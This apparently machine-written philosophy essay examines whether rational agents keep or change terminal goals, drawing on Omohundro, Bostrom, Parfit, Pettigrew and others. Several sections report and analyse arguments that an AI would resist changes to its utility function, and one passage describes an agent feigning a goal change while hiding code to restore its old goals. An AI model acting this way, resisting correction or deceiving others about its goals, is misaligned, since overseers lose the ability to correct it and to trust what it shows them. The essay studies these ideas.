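People often don't know why they do things, so asking people or models for their reasons may not reveal their goals. De Wit and colleagues report that people's stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour they have repeated many times. In their experiment with popcorn and M&Ms, people who had trained for three days were more likely to say that they pressed without having to remember to, yet they adjusted to the change just as well as the others. A sincere answer can also name a means instead of a terminal goal, as it did when the man said he wanted to own a house but actually wanted never to have to move again.

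Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so a model can give a plausible reason for a choice whether or not that reason influenced it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. Both the choices and the denial are answers to questions, so when they conflict, neither is enough by itself to establish the model's goals.

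### Mixed motives and means that become ends

Yudkowsky thinks human brains don't keep terminal and instrumental values separate. In most of these experiments, people quickly stopped or cut back on an action once its result lost its value, which would be surprising if they had thoroughly confused the two. But they had practised for ten days at most, and few people would come to care about pressing a key for its own sake. Yudkowsky was thinking of convictions such as support for a ban on guns, which someone may have argued for over many years.

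Researchers could test a conviction of that kind in a similar way, by showing supporters of a ban strong evidence that it wouldn't reduce crime and seeing how many still wanted it. Some might still want it because they had come to value the ban for its own sake. Others might not believe the evidence, just as some students in Málaga kept pressing because they had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers would need to check what each person believed before concluding that anyone had mixed up means and ends.

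The experiments give Ngo less support than they first seem to. He claims that strategies turn into goals, but the overtrained rats show only that an action can continue after its purpose has gone. Allport's examples are closer to this claim. Most people probably know someone like the student who took a course because of its timetable and came to love the subject, so it is hard to deny that this sometimes happens, though such examples can't show how often.

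Allport's reply to McDougall also suggests which strategies become goals, something Ngo's account doesn't predict. If people come to love activities they can never fully master, it makes sense that Kate came to love surgery and that nobody comes to love tying shoelaces. But one of Ngo's commenters mentioned people who never come to love their jobs, and these surely include some whose work keeps giving them new problems to solve.

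## Whether a rational agent can give up a terminal goal

Allport's student came to love a subject without planning to. An agent that could foresee and prevent such a change in its terminal goals would have to decide whether to let it happen. Several writers on artificial intelligence think a rational agent would nearly always prevent it, because the change would make its present goals less likely to be achieved.

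### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who could alter the agent's utility function so that it enjoyed burning them. After the change, the agent would destroy books instead of collecting them. Judged by its present love of books, this would be a terrible outcome, so Omohundro argues that the agent would go to great lengths to protect its utility function.

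Omohundro calls this tendency a drive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program it in, because it follows from pursuing some goal rationally. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to.

In Bostrom's own version, an agent is more likely to achieve its present terminal goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. This applies only to terminal goals, since an agent's instrumental goals should change with its beliefs.

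The argument can be written as a comparison. Let U be the agent's present utility function and V the one it might adopt instead. The agent should switch only if

E[U | switch to V] > E[U | keep U],

where E[U | …] is the expected utility of an action, measured by U. Both sides use U because the agent has to decide with the goals it has at the time.

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible over two days. It will make 5 today whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 95 more tomorrow, for a total of 100. If it switches tonight to valuing staples, it expects to make 150 staples tomorrow and no more paperclips, for a total of 5 paperclips. The agent makes this choice using its current goal, which gives staples no value, so it keeps that goal.

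Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If someone deletes the paperclip agent tonight but runs an exact copy tomorrow, the copy will make the other 95 paperclips, so the deletion won't set back the agent's goal. People usually see survival as more fundamental, because staying alive is one of their terminal goals.

The argument is easy to overstate when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that something that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them taken together. Suppose a man loves poker and also wants to keep his savings. Keeping his love of poker makes him more likely to become a great player, but losing interest might serve his goals better overall. The comparison above gives the right answer only if U includes everything he wants, and it then protects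 his goals as a set rather than each one separately.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents would tend to choose if their intrinsic desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had suggested. This bias only makes agents more likely to preserve their desires, and Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win other agents' trust.

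### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can give up its goal without violating means-rationality. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. An ends-rational agent might drop a goal because it decided the goal wasn't worth having. Bostrom's argument concerns only means-rationality, so they ask whether means-rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goals.

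Applied to the paperclip agent, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to goals it has, and requires nothing for the sake of goals it doesn't have.
2. Until the agent switches, it wants paperclips and takes the means to making them.
3. After it switches, it no longer wants paperclips, so it doesn't have to take the means to making them.
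4. At no time, therefore, does it fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
5. Means-rationality therefore allows it to switch.

Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He denies only that giving it up would be irrational.

Hardly anyone would object to the first premise, and the third follows from it. The second is more doubtful, because when the agent decides to switch, it still wants 100 paperclips and knows it will get only 5 unless it keeps wanting them. Keeping the goal therefore seems to be a necessary means to getting the 100 paperclips, and the agent fails to take it.

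Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent would normally be irrational to deprive itself of the means to a goal it will have later. For example, the paperclip agent shouldn't throw away all its wire tonight if it will want to make paperclips tomorrow. But they make an exception when the means the agent gives up is the goal itself. By the time the agent fails to make paperclips, it will no longer want them, so it never fails to achieve a goal it has at the time.

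A critic replied with a version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, since she still wants the wall to be blue. A person is irrational in this way if they don't take the necessary means to their goal, whether or not they later fail to achieve it.

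Ordinary cases support the critic. If a man posts a job application on time and the post office loses it, he has failed without being irrational. If he wants the job but can't be bothered to post the application, he is irrational even if his wife finds and posts it for him. So we can't infer when, or whether, someone was irrational from when their goal failed.

The exception is also hard to limit to goals. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to inherit her house, which will go to a cousin unless the mother signs a will. If she never signs one, her plan fails only after her death, when she no longer has any goals. She never fails to achieve a goal while she has it, but she has plainly neglected a necessary means. Southan and colleagues could exclude her case because a will isn't a goal, but their reason for the exception applies to her too.

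Bostrom's remark about copies suggests a similar problem. Suppose someone will delete the paperclip agent tonight and replace it with a new agent, whose goal the old agent can choose. If the old agent wants paperclips and chooses staples, it has chosen badly. It is hard to see why the same choice would be acceptable if the old agent were instead to keep running with the new goal.

### Goals that lapse and goals that don't

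The timing argument seems stronger for some goals than for others. In another of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter described her goal as minimising the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. On this description, she expects no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she gives it up. Southan replied that there are no failures either way, since eating cake is no longer her goal on Tuesday. He added that cake wasn't the best case for his argument.

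They may have had different goals in mind. Derek Parfit called a desire conditional on its own persistence if the person wants it fulfilled only for as long as she has it. If Ronya's desire to eat cake is like this, she loses nothing by giving it up. But Marian wants the wall to be blue on the second day whether or not she still cares by then, and the paperclip agent's utility function counts tomorrow's paperclips whether or not the agent still wants them by then.

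Southan also defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and people often drop intentions without being irrational. A man who loses interest in a jigsaw puzzle puts it away half finished, without having judged that this would help him finish it. Some philosophers think means-end rationality forbids only having an end while refusing to take the means to it. On their view, the man isn't being irrational, because he no longer had the end by the time he refused the means.

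If the paperclip agent chooses to switch goals while it still wants paperclips, it is more like a man who wants to finish the puzzle but throws the last pieces in the river. He rejects the means while he still has the end. The timing argument therefore works for an agent whose goal lapses, but seems to fail for one that deliberately gets rid of a goal it still has.

One commenter suspected that Southan was imagining goals without desires. The commenter said that an employee who tells her boss that finishing a report is her goal, but has no wish to finish it, is closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan agreed that he needed to say more about this and said he was writing another paper on it.

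### How an agent adds up the future

Other commenters thought the disagreement depended on how an agent values future events. Suppose V₀ is the utility function the agent has when it decides, V₁ and V₂ are the ones it will have today and tomorrow, and s₁ and s₂ are what happens on those days. The agent could judge both days by its present goal, adding V₀(s₁) and V₀(s₂). Or it could judge each day by the goal it will have on that day, adding V₁(s₁) and V₂(s₂). A very short-sighted agent would count only V₀(s₁).

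| What the agent adds up | If it keeps its goal | If it switches to staples | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 5 + 95 = 100 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Keeps its goal |
| Each day's output, judged by that day's goal | 5 + 95 = 100 | 5 + 150 = 155 | Switches |
| Paperclips today | 5 | 5 | Either |

The commenters cited a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, for the conclusion that an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal. One commenter pointed out that an agent that judged each day by that day's goal would want to give itself very easy goals, such as wanting everything to stay exactly as it is.

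The short-sighted agent has no reason to protect its goal, but only if it is extremely short-sighted. If it looks even one day ahead, it will usually see that a new goal would lead it to act differently. In one exception from the discussion, an agent wants to make paperclips and also wants not to kill anyone. If killing people wouldn't help it make more paperclips, it could drop the wish not to kill without changing what it did next.

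Southan answered that he wasn't assuming any of these rules and that his argument wasn't about particular utility functions. But goal preservation still holds for any agent that judges the whole future by its present utility function. If being rational means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, that agent would be irrational to switch goals.

### Prediction and requirement

Omohundro and Bostrom mainly want to predict what advanced AI systems will do. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and leaves open whether an intelligent agent would also be fully rational. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man's preferences are irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man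 could still be excellent at planning. We could predict that he would ask to have a painful operation scheduled for a Tuesday without thinking that he ought to.

Southan says he is not predicting what agents will do. An agent might never give up its goal, even if doing so would not be irrational. An AI might also be unable to change its goal because of how its programmers wrote it, but we could not infer from this whether rationality requires it to keep the goal.

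A commenter offered another reason to expect AI systems to protect their goals. People who care deeply about something, as Gandhi cared about not killing, would refuse any change that would make them stop caring. The commenter thought current AI systems often seem to care about things in this way, and that nobody knows how to build very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom would like, because their thesis is supposed to cover any likely superintelligence, including one unlike any mind we know.

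Whether an agent ought to keep a goal is a separate question. Southan asked the same commenter whether a goal's being terminal was in itself a reason to keep it, and doubted that it was. He imagined an altruist, an egoist and an AI that wants to destroy buildings, and said anyone who thought they should all protect their goals would have to explain why.

Raz gives some support to this doubt in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, where he says that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. If so, the murderer also has no reason to protect his wish to kill merely because he would be less likely to kill without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, on which our reasons depend on what is really valuable and not on what we want. It gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war,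 and who on this view has no reason to press the button that would start one.

So the paperclip agent might have no good reason to keep its goal, even if switching on purpose would make it inconsistent. A person may have a further reason to keep a goal if her life goes better with it. Southan says people differ from AI systems in this way, since an AI may have no well-being to protect.

### A life one cannot yet imagine

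People sometimes change their terminal goals knowingly. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. She may expect to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now.

Suppose Anna, a documentary filmmaker who values her independence, is deciding whether to become a parent. If she reasons like the paperclip agent, she will ask only how well having a child would serve what she cares about now.

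L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people in Anna's position often can't make this comparison. We can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. For example, nobody can learn the taste of durian by reading about it. Some experiences also change what we care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if both are true of it, and thinks having a child is usually like this. Anna doesn't know what it would be like to love her own child, so she can't assign a value to life as a parent by imagining what it would be like to live it.

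Anna could ask other parents or read studies of parents' happiness. Paul doubts that this is enough. Anna may not resemble the average parent, and if she lets the averages decide for her, she sets aside her own view of how she wants to live. Paul suggests that Anna instead ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer that from her present preferences, even though she can't predict what she will discover.

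Paul's argument still allows Anna to judge the new end by some of her old ones. If she mainly wants to finish a film by next spring, she can estimate fairly well how a baby would affect that. Similarly, the paperclip agent can predict how many paperclips it will lose without knowing what it is like to care about staples. Anna's difficulty arises when she wants a life that will feel worth living to her.

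### Giving weight to later values

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that decision theory can be used despite this kind of ignorance. Anna doesn't need to know how much she would value life as a parent if she can say how likely each possibility is. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she would value it at 10 and a 0.2 chance that she would value it at 5. Its expected value to her later self is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

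At 24, Anna wanted above all to travel and make films. Now she would slightly prefer not to have a child. If she has one, she will probably be very glad she did, and if she doesn't, she will probably be content with that too. She has to decide whether to take these later values into account at all. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight.

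| Whose values | Weight | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at 24 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Anna now | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Anna later | 0.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 5.6 | 6.8 |

The later Anna is a mother in one column and has no children in the other, so the 9 and the 7 come from different sets of values. With these weights, Anna shouldn't have a child. If she gave 0.7 to her later values, 0.2 to her present ones and 0.1 to her past ones, the averages would be 7.3 with a child and 6.9 without, so she should have one.

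Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everyone. Anna might give some weight to her younger self because of what she sacrificed to start making films, and less to a distant future self who will have little in common with her. So her old ends count towards the decision but don't settle it alone.

In the argument for goal preservation, only the agent's present values count. If the paperclip agent also gave some weight to its later values, it would still keep its goal unless those values got about two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, switching would be worth about 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 150 ≈ 102, slightly more than the 100 it gets by keeping its goal.

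This calculation assumes that a staple would matter as much to the later agent as a paperclip does to the present one. If it mattered only half as much, the 150 staples would be worth 75 paperclips, and no choice of weights would favour switching. Anna's table similarly assumes that a 9 for the mother she might become means as much as a 9 would mean now. Pettigrew recognises that his method needs such comparisons, and it is hard to see how Anna could check them.

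Giving later values a lot of weight can also favour becoming easy to please. If Anna could take a drug that would make her perfectly content to watch television all day, her later self might value that life at 10. Her present values would count against taking the drug, but her later values could outweigh them.

### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard thinks picturing parenthood as a single choice between two lives is misleading. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes how people come to care about new things gradually, partly through their own efforts. A student might take a class on classical music because he wants to learn to appreciate it. He can't yet hear most of what is good in a symphony, but he has some idea that it is there. He knows that his reason for listening is incomplete, and expects to understand it better later. Callard calls reasons like this proleptic, meaning that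 they anticipate a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp.

Anna might spend her Sundays looking after her nephew. Most of it bores her, but sometimes, when he explains a game he has invented, she glimpses what his parents enjoy and wants to understand it better. If she later has a child, she will go on learning to be a parent long after the birth. Kate could have taken up any career that gave her something to live for, whereas Anna is trying to appreciate parenthood in particular.

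On Callard's account, Anna regards her present view of children as limited and tries to live up to the view she hopes to have, so her old ends aren't the final standard for judging the new one. If she never came to care about being a parent, she would have failed at what she was trying to do, even if her old ends had been well served throughout.

Someone who thinks we should judge everything by our present goals could reply that appreciating children is already one of Anna's goals. That seems true, but she can't yet tell what would satisfy this goal, just as the music student can't test whether he hears everything good in a symphony. By having the goal, she commits herself to a standard she doesn't yet have.

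A harder problem for Callard is that people can come to value bad things in much the same way. A man who joins a cult may begin with a vague sense that its members understand something he doesn't, and years later be certain that he now understands it too. Being glad afterwards proves little, since the paperclip agent would also be glad to have switched once it valued staples. To tell whether Anna has learned something or merely changed, we would have to ask if her new view explains what she noticed on those Sundays, and if it still makes sense in light of the other things she cares about, including some of her old ends.

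## When adopting a different goal serves the present one

The paperclip agent keeps its goal because switching to staples would result in 95 fewer paperclips. If a different goal would lead to more paperclips, the same comparison would favour switching. This could happen because what an agent wants affects how others treat it and how well it works.

### Answering a threat

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe holding his gold. The robber will start shooting the man's children unless he gets the gold within five minutes, but the police will take fifteen to arrive. Handing over the gold probably won't save anyone, because the family could describe the robber's car. Refusing is also dangerous, because the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

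The man remembers a book by Thomas Schelling on the strategy of conflict, and swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the man says that it is agony and asks the robber to go on. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only leave.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He also concludes that people can act irrationally on a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. The drug makes the man irrational for a while without giving him any particular new goal, but an agent can protect itself in a similar way by acquiring a new goal.

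Suppose an agent cares only about money, and everyone knows that it gives in to threats. People threaten it at every opportunity, and each time it pays 60 because refusing would cost it 100. Then it comes to value refusal for its own sake, and others can see this. Now they threaten it at only one opportunity in ten, and when they do, it refuses and loses 100, so its average loss per opportunity falls from 60 to 10.

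| What the agent values | What others believe | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only money | It will give in | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Refusal as well | It will refuse | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Refusal as well | It will give in | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Only money | It will refuse | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |

The agent does much better financially if it visibly comes to value refusing threats, and it would still gain if others threatened it half the time. It therefore has a financial reason to adopt this goal, even though refusing costs it 40 more than giving in would whenever a threat does come.

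The new goal only helps if it is terminal. If the agent would drop it as soon as refusing meant a large loss, anyone who could see this would go back to threatening the agent. The agent also has to care about refusing enough to outweigh the extra 40.

Parfit describes what can go wrong. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The other man escapes by making himself into someone who always ignores threats. One day his former master forgets this and demands a coconut, threatening to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The other man refuses, and they both die.

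Parfit supposes that to become someone who ignores threats, the man had to make himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. He thinks the man was rational to give himself this belief but irrational to refuse the coconut. So it can be rational to make oneself believe that an act is rational even when it is not. Parfit returned to the subject in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) because he had not convinced David Gauthier, who had argued that acting rationally requires acting morally.

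Parfit's verdict on the coconut depends on the standard he is testing, that each person should do whatever is best for himself. By that standard, nobody should die for a coconut. But by the time someone threatens the agent in the table, it has a new utility function. If it values refusing at 50, refusing is worth −100 + 50 = −50, better than the −60 it would get by giving in. It makes no mistake in reasoning when it adopts the goal or when it acts on it. It accepted a small risk of doing worse by its old standard, and in this case it did worse.

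### When others can see what an agent wants

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may change its terminal goals on purpose:

1. Others can see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly. An agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its commitments a terminal goal, and let others check that it has.
2. Others care what its goals are. For example, an aunt may want to leave her garden to a nephew who loves gardening.
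3. The agent has a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be someone whom compassion motivates.
4. Storing part of its utility function costs more than that part is ever likely to be worth.

The person who wants to become compassionate may want that motive for its own sake. In the other three cases, the agent changes its goals because of what the change leads to.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the cases that involve other agents. They think an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its existing goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. An agent with no serious rivals would therefore keep its goals.

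In one example, an agent promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it would gain nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she isn't nice. If the agent visibly came to hate breaking its word, she would believe the promise and both would be better off. A good reputation can sometimes make the promise believable too, but not when the agent could gain enough by cheating once.

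Commitments can also backfire. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. Someone who would visibly hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both people are like that, they will get nothing. Honesty has a less obvious drawback. Suppose a lord's castle is as likely to be weak as strong. If attackers can't tell which it is, they only raid his fields. But if they know that he never lies, he will tell them whenever the castle is strong, so when he says nothing, they know it is weak and destroy it.

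An agent can even adopt a new goal so that its enemies will serve its present one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip agent that visibly comes to hate green paperclips, so that future enemies will make them to hurt it. This serves the agent's original goal by producing more paperclips, but the changed agent will suffer for it.

An agent's original goal is most at risk when the agent changes its goals more than once. In another example, an agent that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To make sure they can trust each other, both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

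Suppose a war would let them make 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half the weight on each, war is worth 50 and giving in 75, so they give in. The agent that once wanted only paperclips now wants there to be none. It agreed to both changes, and each was an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent made the first change, it could have protected itself by also coming to hate any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But they doubt that agents could keep much of their original goals under fierce competition. If agents that were even slightly worse at winning allies and resisting threats died out, each survivor would have to keep giving up a little more of what it first wanted. Eventually, the survivors might all want nearly the same things.

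### Pretending to change, and keeping to a plan

The agent in the table does best by its old standard if it only pretends to value refusal. It then faces as few threats as if it really valued refusal, and it pays 60 when one comes, for an expected loss of 6. Parfit similarly points out that a self-interested person may do best by seeming trustworthy and breaking his promises in secret. Parfit sets this possibility aside by supposing that nobody can deceive anyone else.

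Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent might respond by sincerely changing its goals, after hiding a computer virus that would later restore the old ones. Once changed, it would no longer want the old goals back, so it would have to search its own code for a virus it might have planted and forgotten. Others would trust it less as long as they suspected the virus was there.

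A more basic objection is that an agent that can bind itself to a plan doesn't need a new goal. A shopkeeper can fit a safe that nobody can open until evening and put up a sign saying so. Robbers will mostly leave her alone, although she still cares only about her money. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote. An agent that thinks its choices are evidence of what similar agents will do might adopt an altruistic goal for that reason, but it could get an equivalent result by always choosing as if it had the goal.

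But some agents can't keep to a plan just by deciding to. In another of Parfit's examples, a man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He promises a passing driver a large reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. Parfit argues that the man can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. The driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there. The man would have had to be a different sort of person to get home.

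Whether an agent needs a new goal therefore depends partly on how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, have defended functional decision theory. An agent that follows this theory picks the way of deciding that would have the best results, given that others may predict how it decides. If the agent cared only about money, it would still refuse even after someone had threatened it, because being the sort of agent that refuses has an expected loss of 10, compared with a loss of 60 for being the sort that gives in.

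An agent that considers only what its next action will cause would give in, unless it had a device like the safe or had come to value refusal. Miller and colleagues leave decision theory aside, though they say it probably matters for cases like blackmail. Most people resemble the stranded driver more than the ideal agent of functional decision theory, so caring about keeping their word for its own sake may be the most practical way for them to become trustworthy.

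### A learner that does better if it dislikes thirst

An agent may also need a different goal because of its own limits. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for the rewards that would make a simulated learner score highest on a measure they had chosen. The rewards that worked best differed from the measure itself.

The learner lives on a grid of 36 squares, which walls divide into four connected rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change from one life to the next. Eating stops the learner's hunger for one step, and the researchers score it by the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't raise this score, but the learner can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It has to learn by trial and error where to go and what to do there.

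The researchers tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the learner, over lives of 75,000 steps. The obvious method, a reward for not being hungry and nothing for anything else, worked very badly. These were the best rewards they found:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry most of the time, so the values for hunger matter most. While it is hungry, it does 0.04 better at each step if it isn't thirsty. Every set of rewards that beat the best hunger-only set included some penalty for thirst. But when the penalty was too large, the learner drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

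In a second experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes and escaped unless the learner ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the learner's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 sets of rewards made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open. The learner therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and was ready when food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity in animals.

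These results complicate Yudkowsky's claim that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would eat without valuing eating for its own sake. He seems right about a creature that can work out what happens if it doesn't eat. But the simulated learner had to discover from experience that drinking made eating possible, and it ate more over its life if it disliked thirst from the start. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, similarly says that a designer's goals and an agent's goals may need to differ if the agent has limited computing power.

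However, the designer makes the choice in these experiments. Unlike Kate, who took up surgery for the sake of a career, the learner didn't adopt a dislike of thirst for the sake of doing well by the researchers' measure, because it never had that goal. In nature, evolution takes the designer's place, but it doesn't choose anything. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which rewards evolve through the births and deaths of the creatures that have them. The rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful.

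Avoiding thirst seems to be a terminal goal for the learner. Of two lives in which it never eats, the one with less thirst ranks higher by its rewards. It also can't drop the goal. Even if the food ran out for good, it would do better by its own rewards to keep going back to the water. This would do no harm in the simulation, but the habit of opening boxes could be fatal if some boxes started to contain snakes.

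The learner might not have needed a new goal. Wiewiora showed that a learner that starts with higher estimates of the value of some situations can learn in the same way as one given certain extra rewards. Singh and colleagues did not test this, but they could perhaps have rewarded only the absence of hunger and started the learner with the belief that being free of thirst was useful. It would then have drunk as a means to eating, and could have stopped if drinking turned out to be pointless.

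### Working harder at what one loves

A new goal can also help people with their limits. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Soares points out that most of us work harder at things we want for their own sake, and recommends taking advantage of this.

Soares gives the example of a young woman who wants the fame and money of a rock star, in a world where success depends only on making good music. If she practises the sitar only to become famous, she cuts corners and writes shallow songs. If she comes to want to make good music for its own sake, she plays in every spare hour and writes songs that move people. Soares concludes that she should adopt making good music as a terminal goal.

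He also gives a more abstract argument, in which a powerful being called Omega offers to achieve one of your terminal goals if you replace it with a new one that will take less time and effort than the old one would have. You should accept, because you will get what you wanted and have more time for your other goals. This seems right, and the paperclip agent should accept a similar offer. If Omega promised it 200 paperclips tomorrow in return for switching to staples, switching would lead to more paperclips.

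Soares uses "terminal" loosely, for things people do for fun and don't feel they have to justify. He says he isn't sure he has any terminal goals in the sense of fixed values in a consistent utility function. But the musician who plays because she loves it wants to play for its own sake, so playing is a terminal goal for her in the ordinary sense too.

Parfit has a similar example with a clearer drawback. A writer believes that only her own happiness matters in the end. She finds her work rewarding because she wants, above all, to make her books as good as possible. But this desire is so strong that she sometimes works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. If she cared less about her books, she would avoid these collapses, but her work would bore her, which would be worse. A desire strong enough to make her work rewarding can't also switch off whenever it is about to make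 her ill. Similarly, the musician might turn down a contract that would make her famous because she thought the songs were bad.

Soares hopes to avoid this sort of cost by keeping a goal terminal in one part of the mind while knowing in another part that it is instrumental. But he says in the post he has mostly refrained from changing his own goals like this. According to a note now at the top, he disowns the post, and people can get all the same benefits without deceiving themselves.

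One commenter already used much the same method but denied that it involved changing terminal goals. The commenter pursues one goal because it is the best way to achieve another, and makes sure to stop if it no longer is, which is how people normally treat instrumental goals. The commenter thinks that people lose motivation because they keep looking at a distant goal and seeing no progress, and that they need to concentrate on the nearer goal but don't have to want it for its own sake.

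The musician could find out which of them is right about her by asking herself whether she would keep playing the sitar if she learned that she would never be famous. If she would, she has come to love it, and otherwise she has only been good at concentrating on a means. Concentrating has the advantage that she can stop when it no longer helps, but it may not be enough for someone who can't practise for ten minutes without thinking about fame.

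*On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* discusses virtues. The writer finds it hard to name any terminal goals, and tries instead to become a certain kind of person, such as a loyal one. Loyalty has kept the writer in jobs and friendships that might not have looked like the best choices, but leaving them would have weakened that loyalty. Being loyal also makes it easier to decide what to do when there is no time to work out the consequences.

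A commenter agreed that good people care about consequences, "but virtue ethics is what works". Another cited the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should follow general principles in everyday life and consider consequences when choosing those principles. A third thought this had the order backwards, arguing that consequences can guide us once we know what a good outcome is, but we may need something like virtue to decide that.

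One person in the discussion had helped a friend move heavy furniture, although the friend was always taking favours. The helper wanted to stay in the habit of loyalty for the sake of other and future friends. That makes the habit a means, however firmly the helper keeps to it. Someone who values loyalty for its own sake would help even on the day before emigrating, when keeping up the habit no longer mattered. Such a person is probably a more reliable friend, but may also be slow to leave an employer who turns out to be cheating customers.

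### Wanting to win until the game is over

People can adopt a goal temporarily when they play a game. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that many players don't really care about winning, but make themselves care during the game because they enjoy the struggle. He calls this striving play, and contrasts it with playing because one values winning. He builds on Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. For example, a climber might scale a cliff even though there is a path to the top, because the climber wants more than to reach the top.

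Nguyen's best evidence is what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the funniest part, but only if everyone is trying to stay up. So the players have to want to stay up, although they would be disappointed if nobody fell.

Some people avoid studying strategy between games because they would start beating their usual opponent too easily. This is another sign of striving play, since people who valued winning itself would have good reason to study.

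While they are playing, such players seem to want to win for its own sake, and not only as a means to an exciting game. Suppose a woman is enjoying a close game of chess when she notices that she can checkmate her opponent. If all she wanted at that moment was more excitement, she would pretend not to have seen it. Instead she takes the win, although it ends the struggle she sat down to enjoy.

Her goal can be terminal even if it lasts only an hour. It can also be terminal if she is willing to stop when her opponent feels ill, since people often give up terminal goals for more important things. A harder case is a game that turns dull when a certain win is still thirty tedious moves away. If she suggests that they stop and have dinner, she may have wanted to win only for as long as it was fun. If she insists on playing every move, she still has the goal after it has stopped serving its purpose,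 at least for that evening.

Players usually have little trouble giving up the goal afterwards, because everyone can see when the game is over. Someone who can't give it up may sulk for days after losing at cards, and his friends will eventually stop inviting him.

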